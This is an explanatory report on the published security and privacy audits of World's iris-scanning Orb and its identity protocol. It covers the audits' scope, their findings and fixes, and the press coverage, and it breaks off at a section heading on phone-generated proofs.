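# Independent security and privacy audits of the World Orb and protocol

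## What there is to audit, and how a commissioned audit works

World, called Worldcoin until October 2024, is a project that issues a digital credential, the World ID, as proof that its holder is a living human who has not signed up before. To get a World ID, a person stands in front of the Orb, a purpose-built camera that photographs both eyes and turns the pattern of the irises into a string of bits. Tools for Humanity, a company, develops the Orb and most of the software around it. The World Foundation, formerly the Worldcoin Foundation, supports the project and counts the Orb among its assets. People can also collect a cryptocurrency, WLD, after signing up. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, a cryptographer described the project as a cryptocurrency "funded by Sam Altman and run by Alex Blania" (Altman is the head of OpenAI).

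World promises that nobody can get two World IDs and that nobody can learn from a World ID who holds it. Keeping one promise makes the other harder to keep. A failure could admit fake or duplicate humans, or expose eye images, iris codes or a record of someone's activity to people who shouldn't have them. Both kinds of failure can happen at almost every step of a sign-up, so this section describes a sign-up before covering what the auditors examined.

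### One sign-up, step by step

World's 2023 whitepaper describes sign-up in fourteen steps, several of which World has since changed. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* is a copy of that whitepaper.

World's app first generates a private key and a public key on the user's phone. The private key is a series of random bytes. The public key is a hash of those bytes, which anyone can compute from the private key but nobody can feasibly reverse. The phone's owner later uses the private key to prove online that they are human. A thief who copies it can pass as the owner and can also recognise what the owner has already done with their World ID.

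The user then holds up a QR code to the Orb. (In the field, the Orb scans a code from its operator first, according to *Orb Core*, Worldcoin's documentation of the main program on the device.) The 2023 design used an image on a screen so that the Orb would learn nothing about the phone or its network. But the image comes from a stranger, and a bug in the software that reads it could let anyone with a suitably crafted image take control of the Orb. *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review* (Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap, 2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, included this possibility in its list of questions.

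The eye images are the next thing to audit. The Orb looks for a face, photographs the irises and checks for fraud using thermal, infrared and 3D sensors. The security risk is that a fake eye could pass as a live one, and the privacy risk is that the images could stay on the Orb's disk, end up in a log file or be sent to a server. In 2023 the images stayed off World's servers by default, but users could opt in to sending encrypted copies for training. Since March 2024 World has used what it calls personal custody. Tools for Humanity says the Orb now holds the data only in temporary memory, deletes it after the check and leaves an encrypted copy on the user's device.

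The Orb computes the iris code from its images. Two photographs of the same eye never give exactly the same bits, so the software measures the fractional Hamming distance between codes, which is the share of bits that differ among those usable in both. A mask marks the unusable bits, for instance where an eyelid covered the iris. If 1,000 bits are usable and 200 of them differ, the distance is 0.2. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in roughly half their bits, so a distance well below 0.5 points to the same eye. An iris code identifies a person even though it is not a photograph, and people cannot change their irises as they can a password. Anyone with a leaked list of codes and a good picture of someone's iris could check whether that person is on the list.

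The Orb now puts the iris code and the user's public key into a message and signs it. The signing key is stored in a secure element, a separate chip built to protect secrets. World's servers accept the message only if the signature comes from a trusted Orb. Security depends heavily on this chip, because an attacker who could make it sign at will could invent iris codes without needing fake eyes. To protect the user's privacy, the message must also cross the internet without anyone being able to read the iris code.

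#### The uniqueness check, and splitting data into shares

The Orb cannot do the next step alone, because the new code must be compared with every code already registered. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity ran this check on its own server in 2023, and the service kept a copy of each accepted code. The database was therefore the obvious target for theft. A bad matching threshold would also let duplicates in or turn honest people away. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* suggests that alcohol, which dilates the pupil, and eye disorders may interfere with iris recognition.

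To protect iris codes from theft, World splits each one into shares and gives them to different servers. For example, suppose the secret is 7 and the arithmetic wraps around at 100 the way a clock wraps at 12. If the first server gets a random number, 52, the second gets 55. The two shares add up to 107, which wraps to 7, but either one alone is random noise.

The servers can also compute on the shares they hold. Suppose a second secret, 5, is split into 91 and 14. The first server adds its two shares and gets 43 after wrapping, and the second gets 69. Those results add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 7 and 5, without either server holding either secret. Comparing iris codes also requires multiplication, which is harder to do with shares, but the same principle applies. This technique is called multi-party computation.

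The first version used two servers. Least Authority, a Berlin security firm, reviewed it in *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check* (2024) and noted that the design assumes a "semi-honest" setting, in which every server follows the protocol and learns nothing about the others' shares. If the operators pooled their shares, they could reconstruct the iris codes. Splitting the data therefore means trusting several parties not to collude instead of trusting one company, and how much protection this gives depends on who the parties are. The second version, which Least Authority reviewed later in 2024, uses three servers.

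#### Getting a World ID and using it

If the code is new, World adds the user's public key to a list kept by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Adding keys one at a time could have cost more than $100 per key in fees at 2023 prices, so a server collects them into batches and submits a proof to the blockchain that it has updated the list correctly. This server also had to be trusted, although the whitepaper calls the Orb the only trusted component in the system. Another chapter of the same whitepaper, copied in WorldDAO's *Protocol*, says that the batch proof did not yet show that the keys came from an Orb. Whoever ran the server could in principle have added keys for people who do not exist.

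After this the Orb is out of the picture. Suppose a website wants one vote per human. The user's phone sends it a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. In this case the statement has three parts:

- the user knows the private key behind some public key;
- that public key is on World's list;
- a number called the nullifier is the correct hash of the private key and this particular vote.

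The site never learns which public key is the voter's. It stores the nullifier, and if the same person tries to vote again, the proof produces the same nullifier and the site rejects the vote. A different vote or a different site gives a different nullifier, so two sites cannot match up their records.

Anyone who can forge proofs can vote as often as they like. World's proof system, Groth16, lets anyone who keeps the secret from its trusted setup, the one-time generation of its parameters, forge them. A site that fails to check what a proof was for could accept one made for another purpose. To build a proof, the phone requests data from a server about its own place on the list, and that server can then connect the phone's internet address with its public key. The whitepaper calls this a minor breach of privacy and suggests an anonymising network.

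In April 2026 World released version 4.0 of the protocol. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, version 4.0 replaces the credential tied to one device with an account that works across several, lets users change keys, and makes each nullifier single-use. Audits from 2023 to 2025 covered earlier designs.

### How the audit itself runs

In the security industry, the company being audited usually orders the audit and pays for it. Tools for Humanity, acting on behalf of the Foundation, engaged Trail of Bits to audit the Orb. A large advantage of this arrangement is that auditors get access no outsider would. Trail of Bits had full access to source code and a login on two test Orbs. The arrangement also gives the client a say in what the auditors examine.

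That discussion produces the scope. Czarnota and colleagues listed the questions they would try to answer, the programs they would read, and the non-goals they had agreed with the client, which included definitively proving any of the privacy claims, attesting that particular deployed Orbs satisfy them, and quantifying the harm malicious employees might do. These exclusions are probably the best place for a reader in a hurry to start.

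The auditors work on one frozen version of the code. They identify it by a fingerprint so that anyone with access to the repository can later tell exactly which code they read. The Orb audit covered release 3.0.10. ID Tech's *Worldcoin's Biometric Data Handling is Solid, Auditor Reports* pointed out that Orbs were already running 4.0.34 when the results came out in March 2024.

A commissioned audit also ends when its allotted time runs out. Trail of Bits spent six engineer-weeks on the Orb in August 2023. (The firm gives the dates as 7 to 26 August but puts the kickoff call on the 14th; three people working for two weeks fits the later start better.) The first round of code review took five weeks for Least Authority's *Worldcoin Protocol Cryptography* (2023) and three days for its *Groth16 Verifier in EVM Smart Contract* (2023), which concerned a single proposed change to one library. Trail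 of Bits warns readers not to treat its findings as a complete list of a system's flaws, because even skilled reviewers may miss some in the time they have.

Trail of Bits grades each finding by severity, meaning the damage the flaw could do, and by difficulty, meaning how hard it is to exploit. A "high" severity flaw could affect numerous users and have serious reputational, legal or financial implications, a "medium" one puts user information at risk, and an "informational" one poses no immediate risk. "Low" severity covers risks the client has not indicated are important, so the client's priorities affect the grading as well as the scope. "Low" difficulty means that public tools for the attack exist or could be scripted, while "high" difficulty means the attacker needs privileged access, complex technical knowledge or a second weakness. Readers need both grades because a severe flaw that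 only an insider could exploit is a different problem from one that anyone could exploit. Least Authority does not use these scales. It separates issues from suggestions and describes the impact and feasibility of each issue in words.

The client then fixes the problems, and the auditors return for a short fix review, which Least Authority calls a verification review. Trail of Bits spent three days on its fix review in December 2023 and marked each finding resolved, partially resolved or unresolved. The firm states that the review covers specific areas and is not a fresh analysis of the system, so it could miss a problem that a fix caused elsewhere.

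The last step is publication, which is the client's decision. Trail of Bits publishes the reports "our clients clear for release", and it made the Orb report public at Tools for Humanity's request. The draft was ready on 28 August 2023. The firm revised it in October to incorporate client feedback and published it on 14 March 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Trail of Bits completes Worldcoin security audit*.

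Least Authority encourages clients to share final reports. But if critical issues are still unaddressed, it says it advises against publishing and suggests alerting users and other stakeholders to the impact. This is reasonable, since a detailed report on an unfixed flaw would show attackers how to exploit it. As a result, published reports tend to cover systems whose worst known problems have already been addressed. If a client never clears a report for publication, outsiders may not know that the audit took place.

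### The published reviews, 2023 to 2026

Eleven published reviews can be confirmed, nine of them by Least Authority. The firm first reviewed the proofs and the batching of keys, then covered the upgraded batching code in *Worldcoin Cryptography Second Review Updated Final Audit Report* (2024). It reviewed iris-code matching three times. The second of those reviews is *SMPC Protocol (Second Review)* (2024), and Least Authority (2025) announced the third on its blog. Its *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025) and *MPC Circuit* (2025) concern a project to let people keep biometric data on their own phones and still use it to authenticate. The firm finished the newest review, of a toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs on mobile devices, in May 2026. The Nethermind entry is based on the whitepaper and on Odaily, a news service that listed the contracts involved.

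| Firm | Dates | Target | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nethermind | From April 2023 | Smart contracts for World ID, its bridge to other blockchains, and the WLD token and grants | Worldcoin (exact entity unconfirmed) |
| Least Authority | 10 April to 26 July 2023 | Protocol cryptography: proofs, batching of keys, developer portal | Tools for Humanity |
| Czarnota and colleagues (Trail of Bits) | August 2023; fix review December 2023; report 20 February 2024 | Orb software, release 3.0.10 | Tools for Humanity, for the Worldcoin Foundation |
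| Least Authority | 16 to 25 August 2023 | Groth16 proof verifier for Ethereum | Worldcoin |
| Least Authority | 27 September to 7 December 2023; updated 14 February 2024 | Upgrades to key batching and the sign-up sequencer | Worldcoin |
| Least Authority | 26 February to 4 April 2024 | Iris-code matching on shares, first version (two servers) | Worldcoin |
| Least Authority | July to 22 November 2024 | Iris-code matching, second version (three servers) | Tools for Humanity |
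| Least Authority | October 2024 to 2 January 2025 | Mobile IrisCode self-custody upgrade | Tools for Humanity |
| Least Authority | Announced February 2025; exact dates unconfirmed | Changes to the second version of iris-code matching | World |
| Least Authority | January to 7 March 2025 | MPC circuit for the self-custody upgrade | Tools for Humanity |
| Least Authority | Final report 11 May 2026 | ZK Prover toolkit | Tools for Humanity |

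Other reviews may well exist. For example, Least Authority's announcements have no separate entry for the review it finished in April 2024, which appears only in the notice for the next review.

Trail of Bits reviewed the Orb's software, though news coverage could suggest that it audited the whole device. CryptoSlate, for example, wrote that the auditors recommended hardening the Orb's "software and hardware configurations". The audit explicitly excluded the hardware, as well as the bootloader configuration (which governs how the machine starts up), driver modifications, the small programs that run in a protected part of the processor, and the interface to the secure element. It also excluded the program that requests iris-code signatures from the secure element, although the servers rely on those signatures to tell a real Orb from an impostor.

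None of the eleven reviews covers the hardware. In July 2023 Least Authority wrote that further audits were planned, one of the Orb and one "Holistic Review" of the protocol. The Orb's software was reviewed the next month. Nothing in the table matches the description of the Holistic Review.

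## The 2023 review of the Orb's software

Czarnota and colleagues, three consultants at Trail of Bits, spent two weeks in August 2023 reviewing the software that runs inside the Orb. Theirs is the only one of the eleven confirmed reviews that covers this software. They reviewed release 3.0.10, nicknamed Imaginative Imp, which combined Tools for Humanity's own programs, mostly written in Rust, with a customised version of Debian Linux. World froze this code on 8 July 2023, according to Coinlive.

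The auditors could log in to both of their test Orbs, one set up for development and one for production. Tools for Humanity says that ordinary production Orbs do not allow logins, so the company had to unlock the second device, which therefore differed slightly from Orbs in public use. The auditors read the code, ran tools that search for known kinds of mistakes, and inspected both devices while they were running.

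### The four claims

Tools for Humanity asked the auditors to check four claims about how the Orb handles people's data. The auditors found nothing that contradicted them, but some of the checks were much weaker than others.

The company said that by default the Orb stores no personally identifiable information and sends out none except the iris code. Czarnota and colleagues traced a sign-up through the code and found that the message to World's servers contained a user ID, the iris codes, the versions of the iris software, the IDs of the Orb and its operator, and a signature. The Orb sent eye images only if the user had opted in. So the claim holds as long as the user ID doesn't count as personally identifiable information.

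The auditors saw two ways that images from a default sign-up could end up on the disk in future. Linux can move data from memory to disk when memory runs short (swapping), and it can save a crashed program's memory to a file (a core dump). Swapping was off and the production Orb's settings made a core dump unlikely, but a later configuration change could undo either protection.

Users could opt in to let the Orb store their images and send them to World. The company claimed that the Orb encrypts these images and cannot decrypt them afterwards. The Orb's code contains a public key, but the production software does not include the matching private key. The Orb creates a temporary key pair, uses it with the public key to encrypt the data, and then destroys the temporary pair. The auditors found no unencrypted copies. This is good evidence that someone who stole an Orb's disk could not read the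 images on it. But whoever holds the private key can read them, and the auditors did not examine World's servers.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the Orb takes nothing from a user's phone beyond the contents of the QR code. The auditors looked at the programs running on the device and at its open network ports, and saw nothing else coming in. They wrote that they had assumed good intentions and had not looked for malware. This is a normal assumption in a code review, but it means the result depends partly on trusting the company that made the claim.

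The last claim was that the Orb handles the iris code securely. The auditors found three uses of the code:

- The software writes it to a log if developers switch on a feature called "log-iris-data" when they build the program. Production builds leave this off.
- The software hashes it, together with other data, to produce the signature.
- The software sends it to World's servers in a single request.

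That request travels over an encrypted connection, and the Orb accepts a server only if its certificate traces back to an Amazon or Google root certificate. An attacker who controlled either root certificate could impersonate World's server and read the iris code. The auditors thought typical attackers could not do this.

All these results come from people reading one version of the code, and a later version could start logging iris codes by accident. The auditors therefore recommended taint tracking, in which a tool follows sensitive data through a program and raises an alarm if the data reaches the wrong place. They had not found a robust tool that does this for Rust.

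### The twelve findings

Trail of Bits' web page on the review, *Worldcoin*, lists one high-severity finding, three medium, one low, six informational and one undetermined. The auditors rated nine of the twelve findings highly difficult to exploit.

| Finding | Severity | Difficulty | Status in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in the barcode library | High | High | Resolved |
| Scanner accepts barcode types it does not need | Medium | High | Resolved |
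| Weak settings for web connections | Medium | High | Partially resolved |
| Third-party build scripts not tied to exact versions | Medium | Medium | Resolved |
| Free disk space reported wrongly | Low | Low | Resolved |
| User data could reach the disk if swapping is ever on | Informational | High | Partially resolved |
| Expired access token left in the code | Informational | Undetermined | Resolved |
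| Core dumps not disabled | Informational | High | Resolved |
| Linux kernel settings could be stricter | Informational | High | Partially resolved |
| List of updates not verified | Informational | High | Resolved |
| Malformed internal message can crash a program | Informational | High | Unresolved |
| Internal channels open to every program on the Orb | Undetermined | High | Unresolved |

Some of these are routine maintenance issues. The access token had expired in April 2022 and belonged to a service that no longer existed. The disk-space bug could make an Orb with 21 GB free report that it had almost none. The build-script issue is generally more serious, because someone who hijacked a script author's account could have inserted code into Tools for Humanity's automated pipelines. However, the company did not build Orb releases in those pipelines.

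### The barcode scanner

The high-severity finding concerns how the Orb read the QR code that each user holds up to it. The Orb used ZBar, an open-source library written in C, where a small mistake can let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. The auditors tested ZBar by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing between the lines in popular barcode software* (2024) describes how the firm fuzzed a barcode library. The post does not name the client, but the library and the faulty functions match those in the Orb review. The firm began with greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels and soon found a memory leak, in which the library reserved memory and failed to release it. When progress stalled, the firm enlarged the images to 32 by 32, and the fuzzer quickly found a worse bug in the code that reads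 GS1 DataBar, a retail barcode.

In the audit, Czarnota and colleagues described the worse bug as reading past the end of a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. They thought it could help an attacker run code on the Orb. The crash log in the 2024 post shows the library *writing* past the end, which is more dangerous because an attacker may be able to overwrite the data that determines what the program does next. Trail of Bits now says that a malicious barcode could lead to arbitrary code execution. Another researcher independently reported the bug around the same time, and its public identifier is CVE-2023-40890.

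Nobody has described a working attack on an Orb. The auditors did not try to build one, and they rated the difficulty of an attack as high. The leak seems minor by comparison. In the post's example, one bad scan wastes 6 KiB, so it would take about a million bad scans to fill the 6 GiB free on the test Orb.

The Orb did not need to read retail barcodes. ZBar tries to read most barcode types unless a developer disables them, and nobody had done so. If the Orb had accepted only QR codes, neither of the two bugs would have been reachable. The QR reader never crashed when the auditors fuzzed it alone, although someone else had reported a memory leak in it.

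Czarnota and colleagues suggested turning off the other barcode types, working with ZBar's maintainers to fix it and, in the longer term, running the scanner in a sandbox so that an attacker who took it over could do little else. Tools for Humanity instead replaced ZBar with a library called rxing, set to read only QR codes. This is arguably better than patching ZBar because rxing is written in Rust, which prevents most errors of this kind. But Trail of Bits did not review rxing, as CryptoSlate pointed out. At the time of the fix review, the code also still included ZBar behind a configuration setting. Tools for Humanity told the auditors that the setting was only for testing and that production Orbs would not have ZBar installed.

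### Updates and web connections

Orbs download new software over the internet, so an attacker who controlled the updates could get around every other protection described here. Before each update, the Orb fetches a list of the components to replace. The list was digitally signed, but the Orb never checked the signature because a developer had disabled the code for the check and left a "TODO" note. An attacker in control of the update server could therefore have sent a false list without the update program detecting it.

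Czarnota and colleagues rated this informational, partly because the note showed that the developers planned to enable the check. That seems generous, since a planned check does not protect the Orb. Their stronger reason was that the Orb uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that detects changes to the files a device runs from, and this should have kept a malicious update from being used. However, the auditors did not examine how well dm-verity worked. Tools for Humanity has since added the signature check.

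The update program also allowed unencrypted connections. If someone between an Orb and the server had found a way to make the program use an unencrypted connection, they could have tampered with the traffic. Both this program and the Orb's main program, which sends the iris code, followed redirects to other addresses, and neither required a recent version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

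Tools for Humanity fixed all of these settings in the update program. In the main program, it had still not set a minimum TLS version by December. The auditors also wanted each Orb to trust only a Tools for Humanity root certificate and to identify itself to the server with its own certificate. The company described a private certificate authority as a long-term goal.

### What Tools for Humanity did not fix

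Czarnota and colleagues give two different tallies of the repairs. In the summary of the fix review, they count five findings resolved, five partially resolved and two unresolved. In the table directly below it, they mark seven resolved, three partially resolved and two unresolved. The table is probably right, because it agrees with their notes on each finding and with the list on the Trail of Bits website. The tallies may differ because the auditors first marked the two barcode findings as partially resolved, since ZBar was still in the code, and upgraded them after hearing from the client, though they do not say so.

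Tools for Humanity marked both unresolved findings "no-fix" and gave no reason. The first, a crash caused by a malformed message, looks fairly harmless because only the Orb's own programs exchange these messages and the auditors found no way for an outsider to trigger it. The second is that any program on the Orb could read from and write to three of the sockets that programs use to pass data to one another. The auditors rated its severity "undetermined" because they did not establish how much damage this could do.

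The partial repairs also leave gaps. Tools for Humanity did not lock user data into memory, so the data is still protected from swapping only while swapping stays off. The company disabled one risky kernel feature but had to withdraw another improvement, KASLR, because it crashed the device's startup firmware. KASLR loads the core of the operating system at an unpredictable place in memory, which makes bugs like the one in ZBar harder to turn into a full takeover.

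The auditors also ran an automated check on eight of the Orb's background services. It flagged all eight for having administrator privileges and full access to the file system. The auditors recommended reviewing each warning by hand but did not make this a numbered finding, so the fix review does not cover it. An attacker who took over one of these services might have had access to most of the device, so the suggested sandbox for the scanner seems more than optional.

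### What the auditors did not test

The auditors agreed with Tools for Humanity to exclude much of what the software depends on, including the hardware, the interface and the secure element. The auditors could confirm that the Orb signs its messages, but could not rule out that an attacker could obtain such a signature by other means.

World's servers were also out of scope, so Czarnota and colleagues could see what data an Orb sent but not what happened to the data after it arrived. The exclusion of malicious employees matters because they may be best placed to misuse an update server or a private key. The auditors also made no claim about earlier or later versions of the software.

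The auditors ran out of time to fully test two other areas that were in scope: the neural-network libraries that the Orb's main program uses, and a group of outside components that included thermal-camera and video-handling software. The case of ZBar supports the auditors' earlier recommendation to fuzz every such component that takes untrusted input.

The auditors also did not set out to answer whether the Orb can tell a real eye from a fake one, or whether one person could sign up twice. The review provides evidence mostly about privacy and the device's resistance to hacking, and very little about whether each World ID belongs to a different human.

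### How the press reported it

On the questions they had set out to answer, Czarnota and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities in the Orb's code "that can be directly exploited". This wording does not cover the bug in ZBar, a third-party library the Orb used, and the auditors had not tried to exploit that bug. In the same paragraph, they warned that four findings of medium or high severity described potential routes of attack.

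The headlines left out most of this. crypto.news' *Trail of Bits finds no vulnerabilities in Worldcoin’s Orb scanner* went further in its text, reporting that the auditors had concluded that the code contains no vulnerabilities. TradingView's *Worldcoin* carried a similar headline and gave the version as 3.1.10 instead of 3.0.10. Both articles said that the auditors had spent six weeks on the code, but three people had spent two weeks each.

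CryptoSlate erred in the other direction by counting "12 vulnerabilities", half of which were informational. It also wrote that the iris code does not leave the Orb, when in fact it does, as stated in the first claim. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection* got this right, but quoted the company as claiming that the Orb *collects* no personal information except the iris code. The auditors tested what the Orb *sends*, and the Orb must collect more than the iris code because it photographs people's eyes.

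ID Tech was more careful about the version. It mentioned a newer release, 4.0.34, which according to Coinlive first came out on 17 January 2024, about six weeks after the fix review. The auditors had checked individual fixes by then, but not that release as a whole.

### Personal custody changed the data flow

On 22 March 2024, eight days after the audit came out, World introduced personal custody and stopped offering to store people's images. It had first announced the plan in December 2023, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* (2024). It therefore published the audit knowing that it would soon replace part of what the auditors had tested.

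Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) describes the new process. The user's phone generates a pair of keys and sends the public key to World's servers. The servers create further keys for data that needs a second layer of encryption, and pass the public keys to the Orb. After taking its pictures, the Orb encrypts and signs the data, sends it to the servers and deletes the images. The phone then downloads the encrypted data, and the servers delete their copy. World says its servers cannot decrypt anything they pass along.

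This affects most of what the auditors had checked. In the default sign-up they tested, eye images never left the Orb, but under personal custody encrypted images leave it at every sign-up. The auditors had checked encryption with a single public key written into the Orb's code, but the Orb now uses keys that it receives through World's servers. They had also confirmed that the iris code left the Orb in only one request. According to Tools for Humanity's *User Terms And Conditions*, the data sent to the phone now includes the iris code and the shares the Orb splits it into for the uniqueness check.

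The new design may well be better for privacy, since World no longer holds a key that opens everyone's images. But users still have to trust the Orb to delete the originals and to encrypt the copies with the right keys, so Tiago Sada, an executive at Tools for Humanity, went too far when he told The Block that the design gives users the peace of mind of "not needing to trust anyone". Anyone who could substitute their own keys on the way from the phone to the Orb could read the images. An auditor of the new design would want to know how the Orb prevents this, which the 2023 review could not have covered. Least Authority has since reviewed the project for keeping biometric data on phones, but not the Orb's own software.

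## The audits of the protocol, 2023 to 2026

Least Authority has reviewed much of the software that runs after the Orb sends an iris code, and Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering firm, reviewed the smart contracts. The auditors found few coding errors in the iris-code matching but had serious doubts about who runs it. They found far worse errors in a newer system that lets phones prove facts about iris data.

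### Proofs of membership

Least Authority's *Worldcoin Protocol Cryptography Security Audit Report* (2023) is a three-person review of World's version of Semaphore, an open-source protocol for proving that one belongs to a group without revealing which member one is. It also covers the program that adds keys to the group's list in batches and the portal where developers connect their apps to World ID. The reviewers judged the cryptography generally well designed but listed three issues.

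One finding was that the software left secret values in memory after using them, so an attacker who could read the memory might have copied a key. World's developers added code that wipes the secrets, and the auditors marked the issue resolved. However, the repair the auditors describe is for Rust code, and the finding also covered a program written in Go.

#### The BN254 curve

World's proofs rely on BN254, a mathematical structure called an elliptic curve. Cryptographers measure a curve's strength in bits. At 100 bits, the best known attack takes about 2^100 steps, and each lost bit halves that number. Advances in number theory in 2016 made attacks on BN254 faster, and estimates of its strength now range from 96 to 110 bits. NIST, the US standards agency, asks for at least 112. An attack at 112 bits would take about 65,000 times as many steps as one at 96 bits.

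A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 2,500 years to complete 2^96 steps. But the margin is thin enough that another mathematical advance could make forging proofs feasible. Least Authority recommended the BLS12-381 curve, which offers about 120 bits of security. World's team planned to upgrade but said that Ethereum did not yet support other suitable curves, so the issue stayed unresolved.

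World was still using BN254 in January 2025. The phone software audited in Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025) used "BN256", which is another name for the same curve in one of the software's libraries. Ethereum added support for BLS12-381 in May 2025, which removed the original obstacle to adopting that curve, but there is no sign that World has switched.

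The auditors also estimated that a known attack lowers the strength of Poseidon, the hash function in World's proofs, from 128 bits to about 114. Strengthening it would have meant giving every user new keys, and World put this off until a major upgrade.

#### The trusted setup

Anyone who generated Groth16's parameters alone could keep the secret used to create them and forge proofs. The usual precaution is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a secret and then destroy it. Even if nine of ten participants collude, they lack the tenth secret, so one honest participant is enough.

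World had held no such ceremony for its batching program. The party that made the proofs had also generated the parameters, so it could have forged a proof that it had updated the list correctly. Least Authority wrote that nobody else could detect such a forgery, but that seems slightly too strong. The auditors also noted that all the inputs are public, so an outsider could presumably rebuild the list and spot a wrong result.

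Users' proofs relied on parameters from a ceremony that the Semaphore team held in May 2022. The auditors had not examined that ceremony and advised World to hold its own. World generated new parameters for the batching program in what it called a hybrid ceremony. This dealt with the worst of the problem, but World kept the Semaphore parameters for users' proofs. The auditors then marked the whole issue resolved.

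The auditors used "resolved" even more loosely for the developer portal, which kept passwords and keys in settings that can easily end up in a log. World's team acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring ways to reduce it, and the auditors marked the suggestion resolved.

#### Later reviews of the same code

In August 2023, four reviewers checked the code that verifies Groth16 proofs on Ethereum. World wanted to change the code to make verification cheaper and support compressed proofs. Least Authority's *Groth16 Verifier in EVM Smart Contract Security Audit Report* (2023) says the reviewers compared the code with the underlying mathematics and found no issues. They reviewed a template that developers use to generate contracts, so the result does not cover any particular contract in use.

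Least Authority's *Cryptography Second Review* (2024) covers a later version of the batching program.

### Smart contracts

A serious flaw in the contracts that Nethermind reviewed in 2023 could have let someone tamper with the list of public keys or take tokens.

Odaily reported that Nethermind raised 26 items, of which World fixed 24, mitigated one and left one merely "confirmed". It gave the share fixed as 92.6%, but 24 out of 26 is 92.3%. Fixing 25 of 27 would give 92.6%, so either the percentage or the counts must be slightly wrong.

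Odaily's summary does not give the severity of the two remaining items, and this omission matters more than the discrepancy. A fix rate above 90% is reassuring if both items were trivial, but much less so if one of them could have let an attacker drain a contract.

### Matching iris codes on two servers

World replaced its single matching server with two in 2024. Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Security Audit Report* (2024) describes a four-week review by two researchers of the new code, which was at an early stage. The shares of each new iris code travelled to the servers unencrypted, so someone who could listen to both connections could have reconstructed the iris code. The servers encrypted the shares they stored, but not the masks that mark unusable bits.

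The auditors found that the code followed its specification. They assumed that the protocol itself was secure, because World's engineers had put it together by hand and had no proof of its security. The review would therefore not have caught a security flaw in the design. The auditors reported only minor problems, which World addressed. Some third-party libraries had known flaws, and the code would divide by zero if an iris code had no usable bits.

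The auditors wrote in their final report, dated 4 April 2024, that World was not yet using the code in production. CryptoSlate, reporting World's announcement in May, wrote that World had finished moving to the new system in March. The auditors may have been describing the version they received in February. If so, World switched systems before they finished the report, and it is unclear whether the live system encrypted its queries from the start. World has since deleted the old database of iris codes and released the new code for anyone to use, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*.

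At the time, Tools for Humanity and the Foundation's European establishment took part in the computation, and outside operators were only being considered. Splitting the codes this way made theft harder but did little to protect users from the project itself.

### Three servers and a single point of failure

The next version used three servers and hid the masks as well as the codes. Any two servers together have enough information to recover an iris code, but one alone does not. The method hides each secret as the starting height of a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The servers receive the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. One height does not reveal the secret, because the slope could be anything, but any two heights determine the line and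 therefore its starting height.

Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) records that World's team told the auditors that "Worldcoin" and Tools for Humanity ran two of the three servers and that the team had not yet chosen the third operator. Those two closely connected organisations could have reconstructed every iris code without the third. Adding a third server can make collusion easier, because three pairs of operators could then collude instead of one. The auditors recommended more independent operators.

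#### Why one bad server is enough

The protocol is secure only in the semi-honest setting, in which every server follows the rules. In the earlier example of adding 7 and 5, the two servers got 43 and 69, whose sum wraps around to 12. If one of them reports 50 instead of 43, the answer becomes 19, and the other server cannot tell. A dishonest server could similarly falsify a comparison of iris codes to make someone who had already signed up look new. In some protocols of this kind, a server can also send malformed messages to learn about data it shouldn't see.

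A hacker who takes over a server can do the same, even if everyone at the operator is honest, so the whole system is only as secure as its worst-protected server. Least Authority therefore called one malicious server "a realistic single point of failure".

The auditors saw two ways to fix this. World could adopt a protocol that stays secure even when a server cheats, or it could make cheating harder, for example by having each server prove that it did its work correctly or run inside a trusted execution environment. Such an environment is a protected part of a processor, meant to stop even the machine's owner from interfering. World's team said it was considering these environments. The auditors did not verify that any were in use, because deployment was out of scope.

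All three servers also ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Using several providers would help, but the research paper behind the design suggests that the servers need to be close together to be fast enough. Least Authority recommended a separate audit of the deployment, but none of the confirmed reviews is such an audit.

#### A bug the auditors missed

The servers use a cipher called ChaCha to generate streams of random-looking numbers, which hide the data the servers exchange. A counter has to advance so that the stream doesn't repeat. The auditors found that the code handled this counter incorrectly in one place and suggested a correction. While investigating, World's developers discovered another mistake that kept the counter at zero.

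Reusing a stream seems considerably worse than the other mistake, because it can reveal how two hidden messages differ. The auditors did not assess what harm the reuse could have done. World fixed both mistakes.

#### What happened next

Least Authority recorded no change of operators or cloud provider in its fix review of November 2024. World may have brought in other operators since, but their independence would depend on more than whether Tools for Humanity owns them. For example, a firm that World also pays for audits would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with World.

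The third review of the matching code did not address this. One researcher spent the second half of October 2024 reviewing the 297 updates merged since the previous review, about 25 per working day. Some were routine. World had added support for both eyes, a way to delete iris codes and a faster method of searching the database. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Third Review) Security Audit Report* (2025) lists no issues and suggests writing a specification, which World did, and making the comparison of codes more efficient.

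It is unclear how closely the researcher examined the search method. The agreed scope excluded the code that runs on ordinary processors, but one suggestion concerns files in that code. The method, HNSW, normally saves time by comparing a new entry with only some of the old ones, so it can miss a match. A missed match could let one person get a second World ID. The review does not measure how often HNSW misses a match.

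### Proofs made on the phone

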